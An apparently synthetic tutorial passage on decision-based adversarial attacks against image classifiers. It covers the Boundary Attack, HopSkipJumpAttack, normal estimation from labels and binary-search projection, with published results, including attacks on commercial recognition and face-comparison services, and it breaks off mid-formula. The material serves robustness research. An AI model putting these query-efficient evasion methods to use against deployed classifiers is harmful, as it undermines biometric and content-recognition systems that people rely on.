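# Boundary-walking adversarial attacks: binary search along lines and semicircles

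## What can the attacker see, and what is it looking for?

A boundary-walking adversarial attack looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a different answer. The attacker can send inputs and read the classifier's answers but can see nothing else. It starts with an input that already gets the answer it wants, usually one that looks nothing like the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping it just on the far side of the boundary where the answer changes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such method that worked on large image classifiers. Several later methods replace its random steps with geometry, in particular with binary searches along straight lines and semicircles.

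The targets are nearly always image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a list of D numbers from 0 to 1, each giving the brightness of one pixel in one of three colours. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 of these numbers, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier computes a score for each class (1,000 classes for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs) and returns the class with the highest score, called the top label.

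Very small, well-chosen changes to an image can alter its top label. Brendel and colleagues give the example of VGG-19, a widely used image network, which may correctly label an image "tiger cat" but return "bus" after a slight, specific change to the pixel values. The altered image is usually called an adversarial example.

### Gradients, scores, labels

How hard it is to find an adversarial example depends on what the attacker can see. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send queries. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which a score rises fastest, and follow it. Some black-box services return their scores, which lets an attacker estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the scores change.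 In a decision-based attack (many papers say "hard-label"), the attacker sees only the top label. For most inputs, a slight change then reveals nothing, because the label stays the same unless the input is already close to where it changes.

This restriction is severe but realistic. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, point out that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often reveal only the final decision. Brendel and colleagues also expected attacks that need only the decision to hold up better against defenders who hide gradients or add randomness that spoils estimates made from scores. Recent papers keep the restriction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) rules out any access to architecture, parameters, gradients or probabilities, and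 *GuidedRay* (2026) allows the attacker only labels and some reference images of the target class.

Each input the attacker sends is one query. Queries take time and cost money, and a long run of nearly identical images may expose the attacker. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) noted in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that Google's vision service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 25,000 queries, the most they used on any image, would take about 14 minutes. NIST calls the number of queries the primary challenge for black-box attacks and says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, but that figure means little without knowing how small a change counts as success.

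### The problem

Write x_s for the source, the original image, which the classifier labels correctly. The attacker wants the point x that solves

minimise ‖x − x_s‖ subject to φ(x) = 1.

Here ‖x − x_s‖ is the Euclidean (l2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each of the D values. The label test φ equals 1 if the classifier gives x a label that the attacker wants, and −1 otherwise. Each evaluation of φ takes one query. The attacker wants any label except the source's own in an untargeted attack, and one label chosen beforehand in a targeted attack. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) states the problem in this form, and Xu and colleagues differ only in writing 0 for −1.

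A point with φ(x) = 1 is called adversarial even if the classifier labels it correctly, as Brendel and colleagues remark. For example, a targeted attack meant to get a picture of a cat classified as a bus can start from an ordinary photograph of a bus. The attacker needs an adversarial starting point, but it can be any distance from the original image. Random pixel values usually work for untargeted attacks, and any image from the target class for targeted ones.

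### The boundary and its normal

The label test depends on a continuous quantity that the attacker cannot observe, which Chen and colleagues write as S(x). In an untargeted attack, S(x) is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right label. In a targeted attack, it is the target label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. S(x) is positive at adversarial points, and the decision boundary is the set of points where S(x) = 0. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) define the boundary without using scores, as the set of points whose every neighbourhood contains points with different labels. They note that for two classes and a network built from smooth functions, the boundary is almost surely a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. With more classes, it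 consists of several such pieces joined at their edges.

At a point on a smooth piece, the normal is the direction perpendicular to the surface that points into the adversarial region. It is also the direction of the gradient of S, so an attacker who could see gradients would know the normal immediately.

In a two-dimensional example, the source x_s is at (0, 0) and the boundary is a horizontal line at height 3. Everything above the line is adversarial, and the boundary's normal points straight up. The attacker currently holds the boundary point x_b = (4, 3), whose distance from the source, the perturbation size r, is 5. The angle ψ between the normal and the direction from the source to x_b has cosine 3/5, so ψ is about 53 degrees. The nearest boundary point is (0, 3), straight above the source at distance 3, where ψ is zero. The attacker cannot see the boundary or its normal, but it knows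 where x_s and x_b are and can query the label of one point at a time.

Real boundaries look much like this, with exceptions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) cut two-dimensional slices through networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs. In many slices the distance to the boundary changed smoothly with direction; in fewer, the boundary receded sharply between two directions in which it was close. They also found that the boundary is close to an image in several directions, not just towards its nearest point. For each image, they computed a series of mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary of an ordinarily trained network was as close as possible. Moving a distance of 0.5 along any one of the first ten was enough to change the label of every image they tested.

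### Why the nearest point sits at a right angle

Suppose the closest adversarial point lay strictly inside the adversarial region. Then a small ball around it would be adversarial too, and a short step towards the source would stay inside that ball and reduce the distance, so the point was not the closest after all. The minimum must therefore be on the boundary. (Strictly, S is zero there and φ wants it positive, so an attack ends up a hair's breadth beyond.)

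A similar argument fixes the angle. Take a boundary point at distance r with ψ greater than zero, and slide it a short way t along the boundary, in the direction that leads back towards the source. The squared distance becomes

r² − 2 t r sin ψ + (terms of order t²).

For small t the middle term dominates, so the distance falls. In the picture, sliding from (4, 3) to (3.9, 3) reduces r from 5 to about 4.92. This first-order gain vanishes only when sin ψ = 0, so at the closest point of a smooth boundary the line from the source must meet the boundary at a right angle. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to "simple optimality conditions". Researchers with full access use the fact in reverse. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), the smallest l2 perturbation gives a good approximation of the boundary's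 normal near an image.

The argument requires that the boundary be smooth and that the point have room to slide along it. In a targeted attack, the target region may have a corner that points towards the source. That corner may then be the nearest point, and the boundary has no single normal there. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so a point at those limits may be unable to slide further.

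More importantly, the right angle is necessary but not sufficient. To see what else is needed one has to know how the boundary bends. Slice it with a plane that contains the normal and one direction v along the surface. The slice is a curve, and its curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best at that point. In terms of S, the formula that Fawzi and colleagues use reads

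κ = vᵀHv / ‖∇S‖,

with v of length 1, ∇S the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of S. With this sign κ is positive where the boundary curls round towards the source and negative where it bends away. There are D − 1 independent directions along the surface, each with its own curvature. For two networks and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images Fawzi and colleagues found that most of these curvatures are close to zero and a few are not.

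Now slide a distance t away from a point where ψ = 0. The boundary has curled towards the source by about κt²/2, and the squared distance is approximately

r² + (1 − κr) t².

If κr exceeds 1 in any direction, sliding that way brings the point closer to the source, so the point is not a minimum even though the line meets the boundary at a right angle. This can happen when the source lies in a long, narrow non-adversarial valley and the boundary point is at the far end. The line between them meets the end wall at a right angle, but the side walls are much nearer. Paiton and colleagues express the same condition in terms of the radius of curvature, which must exceed the distance to the source if the boundary curves towards the source at the closest point. A point that meets this condition may still be only a local minimum. Chen and colleagues suspected that this happens to targeted attacks that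 start from an arbitrary image of the target class.

### Binary search

An attacker who sees only labels can locate the boundary very precisely if it has two points on opposite sides. The attacker queries the midpoint of the segment between a non-adversarial point and an adversarial one. If the midpoint is adversarial, it replaces the adversarial end; if not, it replaces the other end. Either way, the segment is half as long and its ends still have different labels, so the label must change somewhere between them. The attacker repeats this until the segment is short enough, then keeps the adversarial end as its boundary point. The same search works along a curved path, as long as the path is continuous and one number gives the position along it.

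The search finds a crossing, but not necessarily the nearest one. Suppose positions along a line run from 0 at the source to 1 at the adversarial end, and the points between 0.2 and 0.3 and those beyond 0.6 are adversarial. The midpoint, 0.5, is not adversarial, so the first query discards everything below it, including the crossing at 0.2, and the search closes in on 0.6, which is three times farther from the source. Such lines exist in practice. Fawzi and colleagues show one between two images with the same label that passes through four other regions.

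A more basic limitation is that even when a line crosses the boundary only once, the crossing is the nearest boundary point only if the line points the right way. In the picture above, a perfect search along the line from the source through (4, 3) returns (4, 3), at distance 5, while the point at distance 3 is on a different line. The choice of path therefore affects the result far more than the accuracy of the search along it.

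### What counts as a good result

Papers on these attacks usually fix a query budget, run the attack on many source images and report the median or mean l2 distance reached. The mean is more sensitive to a few images where the distance stays large. Some papers also report the area under the curve of distance against queries, which favors attacks that reduce the distance early. The other common measure is the success rate, the share of images for which the distance falls below some threshold within the budget.

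An l2 distance is easier to picture if the change is spread evenly over all the values of an image. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) follows the usual convention of computing l2 over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, on a scale of 0 to 1. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so a distance of 1 means a change of 1/388 in each value. On a scale of 0 to 255 that is 0.66 of a grey level, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A distance of 10 means 6.6 grey levels. An uneven change can look quite different at the same distance. Changing one value from 0 to 1 also gives a distance of 1, and doing so to a hundred values gives a distance of 10. In a smaller image, the same distance means a larger change per value, so a distance of 1 on a 32 by 32 colour image is 4.6 grey levels.

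In 2019, Chen and colleagues reached median distances on ImageNet of 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted attacks after 20,000 queries. Targeted attacks are harder in principle because every targeted solution is also an untargeted one.

Success rates need more care to compare because the thresholds vary widely. Reza and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful below a distance of 2.5, or 1.6 grey levels per value, and a targeted one below 12. Xu and colleagues use the square root of 0.001·D for both, which is 8 grey levels per value at any image size. An untargeted attack that reaches a distance of 10 on a 224 by 224 image therefore succeeds only under Xu and colleagues' threshold.

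These numbers may also be poor measures of what people notice. The behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no distance in this family, including l2, fits human perception. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 measured attacks with such distances, and each of those 27 had more than 100 citations.

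## How does the original Boundary Attack move along the boundary?

The Boundary Attack is a random walk. The attacker holds one adversarial point, proposes a nearby point slightly closer to the source, and moves there if the classifier still gives a label the attacker wants. Otherwise the attacker stays put and draws a new proposal. The attack uses no binary search and never measures the distance to the boundary. The walk stays close to the boundary only because the attacker rejects steps that cross it.

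### One step of the walk

Brendel and colleagues start an untargeted attack from random pixel values, which they redraw until the image is adversarial. They start a targeted attack from an image of the target class.

Ideally, each proposal would be a random vector of length δr that shortens the distance to the source by εr, where r is the current distance and δ and ε are small fractions. Drawing such vectors exactly is difficult, so Brendel and colleagues approximate them in two moves. The attacker first draws a number from a normal distribution for each of the D values, scales the resulting vector to length δr, adds it to the current point, and projects the result onto the sphere of radius r around the source. This moves the point sideways without changing its distance from the source. The attacker then takes a step of length εr straight towards the source. Both moves keep the pixel values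 within their allowed range.

The inward step has to be there because random noise alone almost never brings the point closer. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, give an upper bound on the chance that it does. For noise with the same standard deviation σ in every value, the bound is

4r² / (σ²D²).

With the paper's noise level of σ = 0.01r and a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels (D = 37,632), the chance that a random step reduces the distance to the source is at most about 1 in 35,000. In this many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the line back to the source, and a step perpendicular to that line increases the distance. The bound becomes useless for very small σ, because a tiny random step does reduce the distance nearly half the time, though only slightly.

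### How the attacker sets the two step sizes

In the earlier example, the source is at (0, 0), everything above height 3 is adversarial, and the current point is (4, 3). If δ and ε are both 0.01, each move has length 0.05. In two dimensions there are only two sideways directions. One leads to (3.97, 3.04), which is adversarial. The inward step from there ends at about (3.93, 3.01), which is still above the line and is 4.95 from the source instead of 5. The other sideways direction leads to (4.03, 2.96), which is below the line, so the attacker rejects it.

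The same thing happens in any number of dimensions if the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step. For every sideways direction that fails, the opposite one succeeds, so about half of them should stay adversarial. Brendel and colleagues use this to set δ. If clearly fewer than half of the recent sideways moves stayed adversarial, the steps are too long for the boundary to be nearly flat along them, and the attack reduces δ. If the share is close to half or higher, it increases δ. The attack has to query the sideways point separately to measure this share, and it tries the inward step only if that point is adversarial. Each proposal therefore uses one query if the sideways point is not adversarial and two if it is.

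The attacker adjusts ε according to the success rate of the inward step, reducing it when too few steps succeed and increasing it when too many do. The largest ε that can succeed depends on the angle ψ between the normal and the direction from the source. In the two-dimensional example, a successful sideways move of length s allows an inward step of about s·tan ψ. At (4, 3), tan ψ is 4/3, so a sideways move of 0.05 allows an inward step of 0.067, or 1.3% of r. At (0.3, 3), close to the nearest boundary point, tan ψ is only 0.1. A sideways move of 1% of r then allows an inward step of roughly 0.1% of r, so an attacker that kept ε at 0.01 would fail every time.

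Brendel and colleagues describe this when they write that the boundary typically becomes flatter near the source and that ε must shrink. The boundary there is almost parallel to the sphere along which the attack moves sideways, so a sideways move gains hardly any depth. They consider the attack converged when ε approaches zero, and on a smooth boundary ψ approaches zero there too. With thousands of dimensions, the inward steps must be much shorter still, because a random sideways direction has only a small component along the useful one.

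Foolbox, the open-source attack library that contains the reference implementation, starts both step sizes at 0.01 and multiplies or divides them by 1.5. The attack stops when ε falls below 10⁻⁷ or after 25,000 steps. An earlier version, described in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, allowed 5,000 iterations with up to 25 trial directions each. The original experiments ran far longer, so these limits matter when reading later comparisons.

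### Distances close to those of gradient attacks

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images each from MNIST (28-by-28-pixel greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and on 250 ImageNet images with three networks. They compared it with three attacks that use the network's gradients. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves along its signs until the label changes. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs a long optimisation that weighs distance against misclassification.

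The score is the median squared l2 distance divided by the number of values in an image. The table lists the l2 distance instead, which is the square root of the score times the number of values. For ResNet-50, a score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ times 150,528 values is 0.015, and the square root is 0.12.

| Untargeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
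| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The Boundary Attack beat Carlini-Wagner everywhere except on MNIST and came close to DeepFool on ImageNet, although it used only the model's predicted labels. A distance of 0.12 on ResNet-50 is about 0.08 of a grey level per value. In a later summary, Brendel and colleagues say that the median perturbation was always within a factor of two of the best attack. The gap in the distances above is smaller, at most about 30%.

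In the targeted tests, the attacker had to get each MNIST or CIFAR-10 image classified as the next class in order, and each ImageNet image as a random class. The Boundary Attack was compared only with Carlini-Wagner, which did slightly better on all three networks (0.93 against 1.22 on VGG-19). The starting point seems to matter little, at least in the one untargeted case shown, where ten runs on the same image ended in two minima at similar distances. The attack also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that hides gradients.

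On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries (forward passes) per image, measured over 20 images. DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 of each. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's vision service once allowed, 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours. Making the change too small to notice takes far fewer queries. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved toward a picture of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

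Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, a company that offers image recognition over the internet. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name and succeeded if that name changed or disappeared. These models were harder to fool. For a few images, such as the Shell and SAP logos, the mean squared change was as small as on ImageNet, around 10⁻⁷. For most, it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which corresponds to 8 to 25 grey levels per value and left slightly visible noise in some pictures. The test shows that the attack can work on a deployed service, but it used only several hand-picked images and so gives little evidence of how often the attack succeeds.

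### What the attacker does with a rejected step

The attack needs many queries, in large part because the attacker keeps little information from each one. When a sideways move fails, the attacker discards the direction and records only the failure, in the statistics that set the step size. Yet if the boundary is nearly flat, a failure indicates that the opposite direction would probably have worked. The attacker also discards successful directions and draws the next proposal from the same distribution as the first. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* attributes the attack's low efficiency to this failure to use earlier results. Brendel and colleagues themselves suggested improving the attack by learning the proposals for a given model, or by basing them on recent successes and failures.

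The first successors kept the random walk and changed the proposals. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, added three biases to the sideways move:

- They replaced independent noise in every pixel with Perlin noise, a smooth, cloudy pattern from computer graphics. Neighbouring pixels then change together, as they tend to in natural images.
- They multiplied the noise by the current difference between the adversarial image and the source. Regions where the two already agree stay mostly untouched, so the attacker has less to undo later.
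- They computed a gradient on a surrogate, a different network to which the attacker has full access, and tilted the random direction towards it. If the surrogate is misleading, the walk slows down but can still proceed.

The main test was a targeted attack on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images and 15,000 queries per image. An image counted as a success if the distance fell below 25.89, or about 13 grey levels per value. The unbiased walk succeeded on 33% of images. Perlin noise alone raised this to 57%, the mask alone to 44% and the surrogate alone to 38%. Perlin noise and the mask together reached 80%, and adding the surrogate raised this to 85%.

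The baseline in this comparison was already better than the original attack. Brunner and colleagues found that with fewer than 15,000 queries, the success statistics were too noisy to set step sizes well, and adjusting the steps from them did more harm than good. They instead started with longer sideways steps (δ = 0.05) and shorter inward ones (ε = 0.002), reduced both after each consecutive failure and reset them after a success. Because the baseline already included these changes, the gains from 33% to 85% come from the proposals alone.

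The surrogate probably contributed little because it was a poor one, as Brunner and colleagues suspected. In the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where they had 1,000 queries per image against strongly defended models, Perlin noise lowered the median distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and surrogate gradients lowered it further to 9.5. Their entry took second place among targeted attacks. Surrogates have remained useful. When Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 29 query-based attacks in a common framework for *BlackboxBench*, the best label-only attack was CISA (Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack), which also uses a surrogate. However, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) objects that CISA and the biased attack both set the surrogate's weight by experiment, with no theory for cases where the surrogate's gradient is badly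 wrong.

### Learning from successful steps

The evolutionary attack of Dong and colleagues comes closer to what the 2018 paper suggested. It keeps a separate variance for each coordinate of the noise and, after every successful step, increases the variance of the coordinates that changed most. Each proposal alters only a twentieth of the coordinates, and those with high variance are the most likely to be chosen. The attack also draws the noise on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 pixels and enlarges it to the 112 by 112 pixels of the face images, which cuts the search from 37,632 dimensions to 6,075. An old rule from evolutionary optimisation adjusts the inward pull, strengthening it when more than a fifth of recent proposals succeed and weakening it otherwise.

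They tested this on 500 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person, to try to make the face recogniser ArcFace treat the two photographs as different people. After 10,000 queries, the mean squared change per value, in units of 10⁻⁴, was 15 for the Boundary Attack and 0.52 for the full evolutionary attack. Most of this gain came from changes other than learning. A version with plain noise, without learned variances or selected coordinates, already reached 4.2, presumably because its step sizes suited the task better. Learned variances reduced this to 3.8, and selecting coordinates reduced it to 2.6. The remaining factor of five came from the coarse grid, which makes the noise smooth. Smooth noise was also the most effective single change in Brunner and colleagues' experiments.

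The evolutionary attack's advantage shrinks with more queries. After 100,000, the Boundary Attack had reached 0.23 and the evolutionary attack 0.16. The gap closed more slowly on ImageNet. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the evolutionary attack's squared change was 33 times smaller than the Boundary Attack's after 5,000 queries and 4 times smaller after 100,000. Better proposals thus help most when the attacker has few queries. The evolutionary attack's squared change was also about 6 times smaller against a face-comparison service from Tencent, in a test with 10 pairs of images and at most 10,000 queries.

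### The same walk with gradients

A year after the Boundary Attack, some of its authors built a version for people who can see inside the model. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from an image of another class and run a binary search of at most 10 steps towards the source to find the boundary. From there they walk along it, but they compute the normal from the network's gradient instead of guessing directions. With x the current point and g the gradient there, each step d solves

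minimise ‖x + d − x_s‖ subject to gᵀd = c and ‖d‖² ≤ ρ,

with all pixel values kept in range. The first condition places the new point on the boundary, if the boundary is flat. The number c corrects for any distance that x has drifted from it. The second keeps the step within a region where treating the boundary as flat is reasonable, and its size ρ is the only setting that needs choosing. In the two-dimensional example, the solution is to slide from (4, 3) straight along the line towards (0, 3), as far as ρ allows. The method also works for distances other than l2.

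On 1,000 images per model, this attack found smaller l2 changes than Carlini-Wagner on all six models tested. The difference was large on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks (a median of 1.15 against 3.24) and small on an ordinary ResNet-50 (0.13 against 0.14). Such rankings deserve some caution, because *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) re-tested 102 implementations of gradient attacks and found that inconsistent set-ups often make new attacks look better than they are. The 2019 comparison was more careful than most, with up to 96 settings tried for Carlini-Wagner. That tuning may explain why Carlini-Wagner did better on ResNet-50 than in 2018, when it reached 0.18 at its default settings.

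The original attack, which uses only labels, had reached a distance of 0.12 on ResNet-50, though on a different set of images. Using only labels therefore made little or no difference to the final distance, but it took far more queries. The original needed about 1.2 million, while the gradient version generally came close to its final l2 distance after 10 to 20, each a forward and a backward pass.

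## How does a binary search along a straight line bring a point back to the boundary?

The gradient version of the Boundary Attack needs few steps because it can compute the boundary's normal. An attacker who sees only labels has to estimate the normal by querying many points around a boundary point and noting which side each one falls on. The estimate gives a direction to move in, but moving takes the point off the boundary. The attacker then finds the boundary again with a binary search along a straight line.

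The attacker can search along either of two lines. In a radial search, it steps from the boundary point into the adversarial region and searches the segment between its new position and the source. In a normal-ray search, it discards the boundary point and searches along the ray from the source in the direction of the estimated normal. HopSkipJumpAttack uses the radial search, while the untargeted versions of qFool (2019) and GeoDA (2020) use the normal-ray search.

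### Estimating the normal from labels

The attacker holds a boundary point x_b and draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1. It queries the points x_b + δuᵢ, called probes, where δ is a small distance. Chen and colleagues estimate the normal as

(1/B) Σ φ(x_b + δuᵢ) uᵢ.

φ is 1 at adversarial points and −1 elsewhere, so the average includes adversarial probes unchanged and all other probes with their signs flipped.

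Suppose the boundary is flat near x_b and has normal n. Any direction u splits into a part a·n along the normal and a part w along the boundary. Only the sign of a affects the label, so after the reversal the probe contributes |a|·n plus either w or −w. The |a|·n terms add up over many probes because they all point into the adversarial region. The boundary terms cancel, since w and −w are equally likely whatever the value of a.

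In the earlier two-dimensional example, the boundary is a horizontal line at height 3 and the attacker's current point is (4, 3). Suppose the attacker probes in the directions (0.8, 0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The first two probes are adversarial. The third is not, so its direction is reversed to (−0.6, 0.8). The sum is (−0.6, 2.0), about 17 degrees away from the true normal, which points straight up.

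Failed probes are thus as useful as successful ones, unlike the Boundary Attack's rejected steps.

### Why the probes must start almost exactly on the boundary

If x_b lies deeper inside the adversarial region than the probes can reach, every probe is adversarial. The average is then a sum of random directions and is unrelated to the normal.

In high dimensions, a probe moves much less towards or away from the boundary than its length suggests, because a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/√D along the normal. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a probe of length δ moves about δ/388 along the normal, so x_b can't be much farther than that from the boundary.

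Longer probes would tolerate a larger gap, but the boundary may curve over that distance. In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran into both problems when they sent 1,000 probes around a single boundary point. None of the very short probes returned the source's label, and very long ones distorted the images so much that all of them were adversarial.

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 concerns the bending. Let L be a limit on how fast the gradient of S changes from point to point. If x_b is exactly on the boundary, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

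1 − 9L²δ²D² / (8‖∇S‖²).

The average over an unlimited number of probes points along the normal if the probes are short enough. The upper bound on its error grows with the square of δD, which suggests making δ proportional to 1/D. Chen and colleagues set δ = R/D, where R is the distance from the source to the point at which the last search started.

The theorem applies to the average of infinitely many probes, so it does not show how far off an estimate from 100 probes will be. Even for that average, the guarantee is useful only when the bound is positive. Substituting δ = R/D into the bound gives 1 − (9/8)(LR/‖∇S‖)², which is positive only if LR/‖∇S‖ is below about 0.94. Since L/‖∇S‖ is an upper limit on the curvature, the theorem may guarantee nothing useful at the start of an attack, when R is large.

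A second correction deals with the gap that remains after a search. The attacker always keeps the adversarial end of the interval, so x_b sits slightly inside the adversarial region and more than half of the probes tend to be adversarial. Chen and colleagues subtract the average label from each label before multiplying (and divide by B − 1 instead of B). If 80 of 100 probes are adversarial, the average label is 0.6. Each adversarial probe then has weight 0.4 and each of the others −1.6, so the 20 rarer probes together count as much as the 80 common ones. Chen and colleagues prove that this reduces the random error once the average label differs from zero by at least an amount on the order of 1/√B, which for 100 probes is a split of roughly 55 to 45. The correction cannot help if all the labels agree, because every weight would be zero.

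They tested both choices on a CIFAR-10 network whose true gradient they could compute, using boundary points from the 10th to the 60th round of the attack. Among five probe sizes, each ten times the one before, their standard size gave the best average agreement with the true normal. That size was 10√D times the search threshold times R, which is ten times the δ above if the threshold is the one given below. Subtracting the average label improved the agreement further, especially when the probe size was badly chosen.

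### Stepping out and searching back

In each round of HopSkipJumpAttack, the attacker estimates the normal to the boundary at x_b and scales it to a unit vector v. It then moves a distance ξ from x_b along v. In round t, it first tries ξ = r/√t, a choice motivated by a convergence theorem for exact gradients. The new point may not be adversarial if the boundary curves across the path or the estimate is poor. In that case, the attacker halves ξ and tries again. Each attempt takes one query.

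Once the step succeeds, the attacker has an adversarial point at one end of a segment and the source at the other, which is all a binary search needs. The new boundary point is

x_s + (1 − α)(x_b + ξv − x_s),

where the search finds the α between 0 and 1 at which the label changes.

The step outwards usually increases the distance from the source at first. In the two-dimensional example, if the estimate is exact, the attacker moves straight up by 5 from (4, 3) to (4, 8), and the distance rises from 5 to 8.9. The line from (4, 8) back to the source then crosses the boundary at (1.5, 3), where the distance is 3.35. The next two rounds reduce it to 3.11 and 3.05, close to the minimum of 3. A step of length ξ multiplies the sideways offset by 3/(3 + ξ), so longer steps would work better here.

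Long steps help less when the estimate is noisy, because most of the step then goes sideways. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared their r/√t rule with steps that shrank as r/t, steps that stayed at r, three constant step lengths and a grid search for the best length. Their rule did best, though the grid search eventually converged at a comparable rate after using extra queries early on.

The same loop can minimise the l∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. The attacker moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimated normal. To return to the boundary, it limits every value to within a certain distance of the source's value, rather than following a straight line, and searches for the smallest limit that keeps the point adversarial.

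### The search is cheap

The search starts with an interval of length 1 for α and stops when the interval's length is at most a threshold θ. For l2 distance, Chen and colleagues set θ = D^(−3/2), which leaves a gap of at most R·D^(−3/2) along the line. A probe of length R/D typically moves 1/√D of its length towards or away from the boundary, a distance that is also R·D^(−3/2). The threshold is therefore about as loose as it can be while still letting probes land on both sides of the boundary.

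Each query halves the interval, so the search needs (3/2)·log₂ D queries, rounded up. For a 224 by 224 colour image, log₂ 150,528 is 17.2, so one projection takes 26 queries. For a CIFAR-10 image, log₂ 3,072 is 11.6, so it takes 18. The larger image has 49 times as many values but needs only eight more queries per search. The l∞ version uses the stricter threshold D^(−2) and needs 35 queries on the larger image.

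Normal estimates take far more queries than the binary searches. HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100√t probes in round t. Rahmati and colleagues counted 42 rounds in a run of 20,000 queries on ImageNet. By the formula, those rounds use about 18,450 probes and 1,092 search queries, so the searches take up between 5% and 6% of the budget. A faster binary search would therefore save very few queries. The attack's efficiency depends mainly on how accurate each normal estimate is and how much distance the attacker gains from it.

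### HopSkipJumpAttack's results

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, a 2018 attack that measures the distance to the boundary in a given direction and adjusts the direction to shorten it. They used 100 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from each of the smaller collections. The table lists median l2 distances. The networks are ResNets, except for a small convolutional network on MNIST.

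| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Opt | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
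| | Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | Opt | 6.79 | 3.76 | 2.07 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |

HopSkipJumpAttack had a smaller median distance at every query budget. On untargeted ImageNet, its median distance was about a quarter of the Boundary Attack's after 1,000 queries and a fourteenth after 5,000. On MNIST, its advantage had almost disappeared by 20,000 queries.

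Part of the early gap probably comes from the Boundary Attack's settings. Chen and colleagues ran it with the suggested settings, although Brunner and colleagues had already found that different step sizes work better when queries are few. The settings are a less plausible explanation for the gap at 20,000 queries.

In 2019, HopSkipJumpAttack still had much room to improve in targeted attacks on ImageNet. Its distance after 1,000 queries was 72, or about 47 grey levels per value, and it had not converged after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues compared it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which reached a distance of 0.96 in targeted attacks on ImageNet. HopSkipJumpAttack got similarly close only in untargeted attacks, after 10,000 to 15,000 queries.

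After 1,000 queries in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the median l∞ distance was 0.057, or about 15 grey levels, compared with 0.262 for the Boundary Attack and 0.287 for Opt.

### Fewer dimensions for the probes

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, kept HopSkipJumpAttack's step and radial search but drew the probes from a smaller space. They calculated that 100 probes in all 150,528 dimensions give an estimate whose expected cosine with the true normal is only about 0.02. In a subspace of n dimensions, the expected cosine is about

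0.8·ρ·√(B/n),

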